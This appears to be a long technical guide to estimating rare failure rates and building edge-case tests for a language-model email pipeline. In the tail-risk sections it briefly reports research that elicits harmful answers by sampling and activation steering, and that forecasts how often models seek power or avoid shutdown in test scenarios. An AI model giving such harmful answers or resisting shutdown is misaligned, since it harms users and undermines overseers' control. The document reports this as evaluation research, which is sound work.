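The overall failure rate depends on the mix of emails as well as the model. If attachment-only emails grew from 1% to 5% of the traffic and plain emails shrank to match, the original pipeline's failure rate would roughly double, from 1.1% to 2.3%, with no change to the model or the prompt. A firm with different mail therefore can't rely on the 1.1% figure.

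A small random test may miss all of these problems. A random sample of 100 emails has about a 33% chance (0.989¹⁰⁰) of producing no failures. On average, it contains only one attachment-only email. A slice that makes up 0.5% of the traffic is missing from about 61% of such samples (0.995¹⁰⁰).

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a pipeline fails on each email with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less plausible a perfect score becomes, and statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

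(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 100 tests with no failures, the bound is 3%. A perfect score on 100 emails is therefore compatible with 150 failures a day in a pipeline that handles 5,000 emails daily.

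The approximation is poor for very small samples. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound as 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is the accepted chance of error (0.05 above). The paper applies the formula to a trial of a treatment added to a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients received the added treatment and none had hearing loss, the trial would show with 90% confidence that the treatment keeps the rate below 31%. Developers can use the same formula to decide how many inputs to test.

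| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate, with 5,000 emails a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 50 a day |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 a day |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 every two days |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 1 every 20 days |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, points out that the rule also works within subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For the email pipeline, the subgroups are slices. If 100 clean tests include only one attachment-only email, the exact upper bound on that slice's failure rate is 95%, so we have learned almost nothing about it. Lowering the bound to 3% would take 100 clean attachment-only emails. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 10,000 emails, but searching for emails with a file and almost no text would be much faster.

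A slice can look better or worse than it really is by chance. If 20 slices all truly fail 3% of the time and you test 100 emails from each, about one slice will get a perfect score.

A perfect score also depends on how well someone checked the answers. A format check, for example, would catch none of the "Dear Elon" errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises that when a trial reports no harmful effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a check catches only half of the pipeline's errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 100 tests with no detected errors is about 6% instead of 3%.

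### How many failures a day, and what they cost

A failure rate that looks negligible can matter at high volume. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that produces a harmful answer to one request in a million. At a million requests a day, it would produce one harmful answer a day on average, though about 37% of days would have none. At the firm's 5,000 emails a day, the same rate would mean one failure every 200 days on average.

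Failures also differ in cost. Suppose an error on a plain email wastes £2 of somebody's time, an error on a forwarded email costs £10 because the reply goes to the wrong person, and an error on an attachment-only email costs £50 because the firm has to recover an overpayment.

| Slice | Failures a day | Cost of each | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24 | £2 | £48 |
| Forwarded | 16 | £10 | £160 |
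| Attachment-only | 15 | £50 | £750 |

Attachment-only emails make up 1% of the traffic, 27% of the failures and 78% of the cost. These costs are made up, but a firm can estimate its own, and even rough estimates are better than treating every failure as equally costly.

Very rare failures can cost more than all the others combined. If one email in 100,000 leads the firm to pay £100,000 into the wrong account, the average loss is £5,000 a day, about five times the cost of everything in the table. To rule out that failure rate by testing random emails, the firm would need 300,000 tests without this error, and somebody would have to check every answer.

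### Testing risky inputs more often

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests needed. Developers test more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures, then correct for this oversampling when they estimate the overall failure rate.

Suppose attachment-only emails still fail 30% of the time and no other emails fail, so the true overall rate is 0.3%. A developer who tests 900 random emails can expect about three failures, which is too few for a good estimate. If half of the 900 are attachment-only, the developer can expect 135 failures. Attachment-only emails are 50 times as common in this test as in the inbox, so the developer counts each failure as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is then 135 ÷ 50 ÷ 900, or 0.3%, which matches the true rate. Random testing would need about 59 times as many emails to be equally precise.

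In general, let *P*(*z*) be the probability of input *z* in real traffic and *Q*(*z*) its probability in the test. Let *f*(*z*) be 1 if the pipeline fails on *z* and 0 if it doesn't. The true failure rate is

Σ *P*(*z*) *f*(*z*) = Σ *Q*(*z*) × [*P*(*z*) / *Q*(*z*)] × *f*(*z*)

The two sides are equal because *Q*(*z*) cancels. The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from *Q*, so a developer can estimate it from *N* test inputs:

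(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*zᵢ*) *P*(*zᵢ*) / *Q*(*zᵢ*)

The test must give every input that could fail some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave those failures out. If an input is much rarer in the test than in real traffic, a single failure on it gets a large weight and can swing the estimate. A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the test inputs, say 10%, from ordinary traffic, so that no failure can have a weight above 10.

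The method saves much less when failures are spread out. In the original inbox, 43% of failures come from plain emails. If a developer tests 300 emails from each slice, every failure on a plain email adds 0.32 percentage points to the estimated overall failure rate, and that estimate is slightly less precise than one from 900 random emails. The test is still much better for studying attachments, because it produces about 90 attachment failures to read instead of three.

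### How concentrated are a model's failures?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that some models' failures are concentrated enough for importance sampling to greatly reduce the number of tests needed. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or 10 failures in a million, compared with 1,000 at 99.9%. (The paper's introduction calls this difference one order of magnitude, but it is two.) Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take ten million random tests.

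The researchers turned nine school arithmetic problems into templates, as *GSM-Symbolic* had done, but with about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models and found that a single value in a problem often accounted for most of the failures. In a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, which appeared in one version in 31. In one answer, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the ratio included a 1 for the cups of water, because the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

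A developer wouldn't guess that 2/7 is a risky fraction, so the researchers used a procedure called the *cross-entropy method* to find such values:

1. The software draws versions of a problem at random, with every value equally likely, and runs the model on them.
2. It raises the probability of values that appear in the failures, using the weights *P*/*Q* to correct for values it has already been favouring.
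3. It draws a new batch with these probabilities and repeats the process, for ten rounds in all.
4. It mixes in some ordinary random draws and estimates the overall failure rate with the importance sampling formula.

This method's best result by far was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where random sampling needed 156 times as many tests for the same precision. Each of those tests took a majority vote over 16 answers to the same question. With four answers, random sampling needed only 1.06 times as many tests. Voting removes intermittent errors, so the remaining ones are mostly tied to particular inputs. Across 17 combinations of model and template, the median ratio was 4.6 when each model used the most votes the researchers tried for it. Most email pipelines probably call the model once per email, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well without voting.

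Their estimates reveal differences between models that would look equal on an ordinary test. On a problem about fish, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time, Gemini 0.033% and Qwen 0.061%, about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. On a problem about dice, gpt-oss-20b failed 2.6% of the time and Gemini 0.3%, so gpt-oss-20b isn't the most reliable in general.

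For the models that never failed on a template, the paper gives an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate. That is the correct bound for a million tests with no failures, at 99% confidence. But the software drew those tests from stored answers to about 100,000 questions. Drawing the same answer again adds no evidence, so the bound is probably too low.

The failure rates also depend on the researchers' decision to make every value equally likely. On the juggling problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on versions that used the fraction 2/7 more than 100 times as often as on the rest. If a textbook used this fraction twice as often, the model's failure rate would be about 80% higher.

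Emails are harder to test this way than templates, because nobody knows the exact probability of each possible email. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a limitation of importance sampling over inputs. For the rarest events, the search often finds no input that triggers the failure, so the estimate is zero, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign that the failure can't happen. Even so, in tests on small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), importance sampling had lower average errors than methods that extrapolated from ordinary inputs.

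### When the same input fails only sometimes

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so an email that the pipeline handles correctly in a test may still fail later. Angell and colleagues measured this effect with 313 harmful requests that a model should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always generated the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers instead sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities and collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

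Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the answers instead of the inputs. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. A firm that uses a model through another company's interface usually can't alter it this way.

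They also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So an accurate failure rate for one wording of Priya Nair's request is a poor guide to how the pipeline will handle another customer who asks for an invoice in different words.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

If a failure is so rare that no test input triggers it, developers can start from milder versions of the same problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, in a method called RARETRAP, to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste money and can stall a pipeline.

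Any answer that reaches 20,000 tokens must first reach 1,000, so the chance of the long answer is a product of larger chances. If *F*₁ to *F*₄ are answers that pass four increasing lengths, then

*P*(*F*₄) = *P*(*F*₁) × *P*(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × *P*(*F*₃ | *F*₂) × *P*(*F*₄ | *F*₃)

where *P*(*F*₂ | *F*₁) is the chance of passing the second length for prompts that have passed the first. RARETRAP runs 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It makes random changes to the settings that generate those prompts, and accepts a change only if the new answer is still at least as long as the shortest of the 100. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it keeps the top 100 and repeats the process.

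With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the first three lengths were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. A tenth of the prompts passed each one, and about a third of the last 1,000 prompts produced answers of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated chance of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.034%. This estimate took 3,700 runs, and that many random prompts would have produced only about one such answer.

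The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%, but this isn't a fair comparison of the two models because they ran on different reasoning settings and a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude. Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against direct sampling in only four cases. The results agreed, but the researchers don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

The larger limitation for a developer is that the prompts don't resemble real traffic. RARETRAP picks random points in a small model's internal map of tokens and converts each to the nearest token, which produces unreadable strings in mixed scripts. Given one of these strings, one model wrote that it should ask for clarification, then kept analysing the string for more than 19,000 tokens. The closest thing to these strings in the firm's inbox is probably an email that the parser decoded with the wrong character set.

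One estimate for the same tested model fell from 54.5% to 0.9% when a different small model generated the prompts, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates in actual use. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. On one fixed set, the chance of reaching 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models.

RARETRAP also needs a failure that varies by degree, such as an answer being too long. Giving the wrong name, "Elon Musk", doesn't vary this way, so to approach that error in stages, a developer would need a number that rises as the model gets closer to making it, such as the probability it gives to the wrong name.

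### Forecasting failures from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, mainly from Anthropic) uses that kind of probability to predict failures that haven't happened yet. Its *elicitation probability* is the chance that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour. A model might handle Tom Okafor's email about Elon Musk correctly in a test and still have a 1% chance of producing the wrong name next time. A test with no failures can therefore still include inputs with a measurable chance of failure.

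The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). It assumes that among the riskiest inputs, the logarithm of *S*(ψ), the share of inputs that score above ψ, follows a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score of the riskiest of *n* inputs, they set *S*(ψ) to 1/*n* and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Suppose the riskiest email in 100 has a 0.1% chance of failing, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. A line through those two points gives about 4.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

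Jones and colleagues tested this on model-written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, and on scenarios that offered a model the chance to gain power or avoid shutdown. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the highest risk among as many as 90,000. For the dangerous substances, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when 900 inputs were used to forecast 90,000. That margin is still wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a system look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

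All these forecasts assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as later traffic. Even if they do, the test may be too small to include every important kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real WildChat messages labeled "toxic" and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models.

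Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that forecasts can be much too low when real traffic contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks. If one email in 2,000 is a photograph of a handwritten note, a random test of 1,000 emails has a 61% chance of containing none. A line fitted to the scores of typed emails is then little help in predicting scores on handwritten ones. They point out that a better forecasting formula can't fix this if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

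The paper's remedy is to train the model so that its highest scores fit the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. A firm that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way, but once the firm knows that customers send handwritten notes, it can collect 100 of them and measure the failure rate on those notes directly.

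## How are tests for edge cases built?

A random sample may contain no emails from people with one-word names, and a search of old mail may find only a handful, but developers can write the missing emails themselves. Each test also needs a way to tell whether the output is right, which is often harder to create than the input.

### Five kinds of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. Developers list the abilities a task needs, such as recognising names or understanding negation, and write up to three kinds of test for each. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples of one ability, with the correct answers. An *invariance test* changes an input in a way that should not affect the output. A *directional test* makes a change that should alter the output in a known way.

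The table applies these to the sender's name and adds two other kinds of test.

| Test | Example | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Short emails from people with one-word names | The developer chose each name |
| Invariance | Replace "Elon Musk" with "my brother" in Tom Okafor's email | The output before the change |
| Directional | Replace Tom's name with "Ana Ruiz" in the From line | The change itself: the output should become Ana Ruiz |
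| Contrast pair | From a shared mailbox: "Could you send the July statement? Thanks, Lek" and "Could you send Lek the July statement? Thanks" | A person labels both: "Lek" and "unknown" |
| Regression | Tom's original email, which once produced "Elon Musk" | The person who confirmed the failure |

Minimum functionality tests are useful because they check one ability at a time, while real examples mix several. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, on judging whether text was positive or negative. It was right on 91.5% of film-review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Templates make such examples easy to produce. With 20 names, 10 requests and 5 sign-offs, software can write 1,000 short emails, and the correct name for each is known because the software inserted it.

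Developers can run invariance and directional tests on any stored email, even an unlabelled one. Both are forms of *metamorphic testing*. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this method checks the relation between several outputs instead of comparing each one with a known answer. For example, swapping one person's name for another shouldn't change whether a model classifies a tweet as positive. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried this in 2019, Google's commercial service failed 15.1% of the tests and Amazon's failed 9.1%.

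A pipeline can pass an invariance test by being consistently wrong. If it returns "Harbour Foods Accounts" instead of "Lek" before and after someone adds typos, it passes. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three models. In 27% of the tests, the model passed although its original answer was wrong, and only about a quarter of wrong original answers led to a failed test. Another 11% of the tests failed although the original answer was right, so checking that answer alone would have missed these failures. Of the 937 failures they examined by hand, about 60% were real faults. Some of the false alarms came from automatic rewrites that changed the text too much or too little.

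Contrast pairs come from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Experts make small edits to an input near the point where the right answer changes, and a model gets credit only if it gets every version right. A pipeline that returns any first name it finds would get the first Lek email right and the second wrong, so it would get no credit.

Regression tests check that old failures haven't come back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and says a regression set should pass nearly every time. One successful run is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

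Tom's email alone also makes a narrow regression test, since a pipeline with a rule against answering "Elon Musk" would pass it and still answer with other celebrities' names. A rule against all celebrities' names would give the wrong result for a customer named Michael Jordan. Anthropic therefore recommends testing cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. Its developers did this for web search, with some questions that Claude should look up and others it should answer from memory.

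### Combining features

Edge cases often involve several unusual features at once. Shankar and Husain warn that simply asking a model for test inputs produces generic, repetitive ones. They recommend listing *dimensions*, the ways in which inputs vary, and choosing one value from each. A model then writes out each combination as an input. They suggest choosing the first 20 combinations by hand, to learn what matters. The sender-name task might have these five dimensions:

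| Dimension | Four values |
|---|---|
| Sender's name | Priya Nair; Sutrisno; María José Carreño Quiñones; Chase Ford |
| Kind of email | New; reply above quoted history; forwarded; answers typed between quoted lines |
| Where the name appears | From line and sign-off (both); From line only; sign-off only; signature block only |
| Other name in the text | None; colleague; celebrity; firm named after a person |
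| Writing | Clean; typos; lower case; two languages |

Five dimensions of four values give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. A cheaper aim is to include every pair of values at least once, so that some test has a one-word name in a forwarded email, another has a celebrity and typos, and so on. Software testers call this *pairwise testing*. The names and kinds of email alone make 16 pairs, so no set can have fewer than 16 tests, and 16 are enough:

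| Name | New | Reply | Forwarded | Between lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya Nair | both, none, clean | From line, colleague, typos | sign-off, celebrity, lower case | signature, firm, two languages |
| Sutrisno | From line, celebrity, two languages | both, firm, lower case | signature, none, typos | sign-off, colleague, clean |
| María José Carreño Quiñones | sign-off, firm, typos | signature, celebrity, clean | both, colleague, two languages | From line, none, lower case |
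| Chase Ford | signature, colleague, lower case | sign-off, none, two languages | From line, firm, clean | both, celebrity, typos |

Each cell is one test and gives the place of the name, the other name and the writing style. Each of these values appears once in every row and once in every column, and any two values from different dimensions appear together in exactly one cell. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) cites several tools that can work this out for developers, including one from NIST, the US standards agency.

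A model might write out the new email from Sutrisno like this:

> From: Sutrisno
>
> Selamat pagi. Did you see Elon Musk on the news? Tolong kirim ulang the March invoice.

The Indonesian phrases mean "good morning" and "please resend". The developers know the right answer is "Sutrisno" because they chose the name before the model wrote the email. Software should still check that the name appears unchanged in the finished email, because the model may have "corrected" it. In this test, the right answer for a forwarded email is the name of the person who wrote the original request.

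The 16 tests include every pair of values but only a quarter of the 640 possible combinations of three. If the pipeline fails only on one-word names in forwarded emails typed in lower case, this set will miss the failure. A failed test also doesn't show which features caused the failure, so the developer has to change one feature at a time to find out.

Some combinations of values make no sense. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, found that choosing each value independently routinely produced implausible requests, such as one for a legal document in a casual tone. If most combinations are valid, Shankar and Husain suggest generating all of them and having a model filter out the bad ones. If many are invalid, they suggest asking a model for combinations directly, though it tends to miss rare ones.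 A filter may reject a combination that is odd but real, so a person should review what it rejects.

### Tests generated from the prompt

*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates tests from a prompt. A model lists the prompt's rules, writes the opposite of each one and creates tests for both. If the rule is "return only the sender's name", the opposite might be "return the name with a job title", so a test might use an email signed "Dr Ana Ruiz, Head of Purchasing". Across 22 prompts, each of four models broke the rules more often on PromptPex's tests than on tests written by a carefully prompted model. The tests based on opposite rules were the most effective.

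But PromptPex checks only whether an output complies with the prompt, and the model that judges this isn't given the input. The wrong answer "Elon Musk" would therefore pass for Tom's email, because it is a name with nothing added, unless a developer supplied the correct answer. PromptPex also can't test a requirement that the prompt leaves out, although its description of the expected inputs may expose a gap. For a prompt that labels a word's part of speech, the description limited inputs to single words, which showed that the prompt didn't say how to handle compounds such as "ice cream".

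Running a test generator once is unlikely to be enough. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) had models write tests for ordinary web software, and no single run triggered every known kind of failure. Using three styles of prompt with one model triggered more kinds of failure than using one style with several models. A team with only one model can therefore get more varied tests by varying its prompts.

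### Do invented inputs resemble real ones?

Without guidance, a model tends to write inputs that are longer and tidier than real ones. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares two sets of questions for a university chatbot that looks up web pages. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the pages, and students supplied 322 in a survey. Gemini's questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' averaged 6.8, with some students writing just "Timetable?" Each of Gemini's questions had a single page that answered it, but about half of the students' questions did not.

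The right page was among the top five search results for 82% to 90% of the invented questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' answerable questions. Always returning the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, as good as the best search method tested. A slower search method also did better than the others on the invented questions, but not on the students' questions.

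Kucia and Gawlik used the generator's default settings, so more careful instructions might have narrowed the gap. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports more encouraging results for similar systems. Invented questions mostly ranked the systems in an order moderately to highly similar to the one human questions gave, though the invented questions were again easier. Invented inputs therefore seem more useful for comparing two versions of a pipeline than for estimating how often either one fails.

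Developers who know what real inputs look like can build tests that match them more closely. Levit and colleagues at Microsoft had a model describe real requests by 21 features, then generated requests with a similar mix. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is identical, the generated requests for creating Excel files scored about 0.9 for similarity to real traffic, while an older set assembled by hand scored 0.284. The product's average accuracy rating was also higher on the older set, at 4.29 out of 5 compared with 3.71 on the generated set. The high similarity score is less impressive than it looks, because the generator copied the same statistics that the score compares.

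Levit and colleagues also asked a model to tell 100 generated requests from 100 human ones. It was right 54% of the time, close to chance, but it called most requests of both kinds human, so this is weak evidence that the generated requests are realistic. When the researchers told it what to look for, its accuracy rose to 65%. It recognised the human requests by their typos, mixed languages and unstated context. These features matter in tests for edge cases, so developers should ask for them explicitly, as in the "writing" dimension.

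If the pipeline also holds a conversation, a test may need a simulated customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave their details up front and showed little realistic frustration. The AI agent serving them succeeded more often than it did with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The human participants were also acting out written instructions, so the gap between simulated and real customers may be even larger.

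In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that simulated the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulation made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and the hardest ones look too hard. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with 39% of US participants, and on tasks where it had failed all five, it succeeded with 31%. Chance may explain part of these gaps, since five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American English, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of standard American English.

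Realism scores can also miss faults in simulated users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six, and their combined scores favoured simulators instructed to accept broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they designed those measures in response to these gaps.

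Shankar and Husain consider invented data least reliable for specialised documents, uncommon languages and groups of people about whom models have little information. A firm may also have few real examples of these, so it makes sense for someone familiar with such customers or documents to read the invented emails before the firm uses them.

### When the grader is wrong

Ordinary code can check most sender-name tests by comparing the output with the expected name, but loose comparisons let errors through. Code that accepts any output containing "lek", ignoring capitals, will also accept "Oleksandr". *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a bug of this kind. The software searched a judge's verdict for "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT", so it counted every wrong answer as right. The researchers noticed the bug because a small model appeared to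 have perfect accuracy on trivia questions.

Exact comparisons can reject correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching accepted none of 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of 115 correct ones, partly because they used different wording. A computer can also store the "ñ" in "Carreño" either as one character or as an "n" followed by a separate mark. The two look the same on screen, but a simple comparison treats them as different.

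Grading errors can greatly distort scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed such bugs and gave the model less restrictive software to work with. Anthropic advises writing a correct answer for every task and confirming that the grader accepts it. If a strong model fails a task every time in many attempts, the task is probably broken.

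A language model can judge answers that code can't compare, but it may make the same mistakes as the pipeline. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. If the pipeline and the judge both take "Osornio" for a misspelling of "Osorio", the test will pass despite the error.

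Adding more judges may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge tended to be wrong on the same cases. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces random variation but not the judge's systematic errors. A judge's score can also be wrong when its explanation is sensible. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a judge marking students' mathematics sometimes identified the key error and still gave too many marks.

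A judge's task is easier when it has the expected answer, but developers still need to check its judgments. Shankar and Husain recommend testing each judge against 100 to 200 examples that an expert has labelled for one failure mode. Developers can use some of these to improve the judge's prompt but should keep 40% to 45% for a final test. They should measure how many failures the judge catches and how many false alarms it raises. The labelled examples need to include unusual inputs, since a judge that matches people's labels on plain emails may still do badly on forwarded ones.

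### Observed or imagined failures?

Shankar and Husain advise developers to write evaluators "for errors you discover, not errors you imagine". They argue that models can fail in too many ways to predict, so a team that starts with imagined failures will waste effort on checks that don't matter. They make an exception for clear constraints, such as never mentioning competitors. Anthropic recommends the opposite order for planned features, writing tests that define an ability before the system has it. CheckList also starts from a list of abilities, whether or not anyone has seen a model fail at them.

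Some evidence suggests that such a list helps. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours using CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for a sentiment service widely used by customers. The team had already tested the service extensively, but it thought of about 30 tests and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a separate study, 18 people spent two hours testing another model. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing, while those who had a list of abilities found 5.5. Adding templates raised the average only to 6.2, so the list seems to have provided most of the benefit. Each group had only six people, and neither study compared CheckList with spending the same time reading real traces.

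The two sides partly agree. Anthropic also tells teams to begin with real failures, and Shankar and Husain use invented inputs before launch or to test a known failure that is rare in real traffic. Much of the disagreement is about how much work the tests take. A language-model judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and regular maintenance, so building one for every imagined failure would be wasteful. But the same few lines of code can grade every test of the sender's name, and one more imagined email takes a minute to write.

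Observed failures better show which problems are common, and they include some that few developers would think of, such as an antivirus footer that stops an email from decoding. Imagining failures is more useful before launch, when there is no traffic to read, and for rare errors that would be very expensive, such as paying the wrong bank account. It can also catch errors that look normal in a trace, such as "Osorio" in place of "Osornio".

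A pipeline can fail a test on an invented email even if nobody sends emails like it. Unless the error would be very serious, developers should search their stored mail for similar messages before spending a week on a fix.

### When to retire a test

Shankar and Husain consider a test that always passes less useful and would run it less often or drop it, starting with expensive tests that need a language-model judge. Anthropic would keep some of these tests. When a system passes nearly all the tests of a new ability, those tests no longer help developers improve it, but developers can add them to the regression set to check whether a later change breaks something.

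For sender names, Anthropic's approach makes more sense because the tests cost almost nothing to run. A judge that grades the tone of replies is a better one to retire, or at least to run only when the model or prompt changes. Developers should also remove or rewrite any test, however cheap, whose expected answer no longer matches what they want. If the firm decides to address customers by the name they sign off with, a test that expects "Somchai Wongsakul" will wrongly fail the pipeline for returning "Lek".

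Changing the test set makes new overall scores hard to compare with earlier ones. If a team retires 50 tests that always pass and adds 50 that often fail, the score will fall even if the pipeline has improved. To compare two versions of the pipeline fairly, the team has to run both on the same tests.

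## Which remedies reduce these failures?

The simplest way to prevent errors in the sender's name is to use ordinary code to copy it from the From line, where the name and address are in a fixed place, instead of asking the model for it. Tom Okafor's email then produces "Tom Okafor" even if he mentions many celebrities, and Ms Osornio's name is spelled as it is in her header.

This works only when the header names the right person. The header of Lek's email gives "Harbour Foods Accounts", and the header of Priya Nair's forwarded request gives the colleague who forwarded it. The code should therefore use the header by default and call the model when the email has a forwarded block or comes from a shared mailbox.

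Code can also reduce how much text the model has to process. In *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing*, Wei, Shankar and colleagues (2025) describe software that searches for better versions of a document pipeline. Across six tasks, 48% of the 29 most accurate versions used code written by an AI agent. In one pipeline for legal contracts, a pattern search picked out the relevant passages before they were given to the model, which cut the cost by 49% and raised accuracy by 3.1%. However, a pattern search can miss a passage with unexpected wording, which then never reaches the model.

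### Label quoted text instead of deleting it

Removing quoted history prevents a model from treating an old request as a new one, but it can also remove the context needed to understand a reply. For example, if Helen Marsh asks Tom, "Shall we cancel the order and refund your deposit?" and he replies, "Yes, go ahead," nobody could tell what he wants without her question.

langmail, an open-source library that prepares emails for language models, can either strip quoted replies or return them as a separate list, oldest first. It recognises the quoting styles of several common email programs in four languages, but its documentation gives no accuracy figures. Forwarded messages are among the text it strips, so a firm that chose that option could lose Priya's request.

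Labels are safer. The model would receive "Yes, go ahead" labeled as new text from Tom, followed by Helen's question labeled as an earlier message from her, with its date. The prompt can then instruct the model to list only the requests in the new text and to use earlier messages to interpret it. If the pipeline already has the original message, code can drop the quoted copies, so the old 10% discount appears once instead of three times.

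Labels don't help when the software fails to find the boundary, and even labelled old text can distract the model. Developers should compare the labelled and unlabelled versions on their own replies, because none of the email tests described earlier measured the difference.

### Check each value against its source

A name or amount the pipeline extracts should normally appear in the email or its attachment. If the model changes "Osornio" to "Osorio", a simple text search for "Osorio" will find nothing. *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes a document-processing system that lets developers attach checks like this to each step. When a check fails, the system calls the model again with information about the failure.

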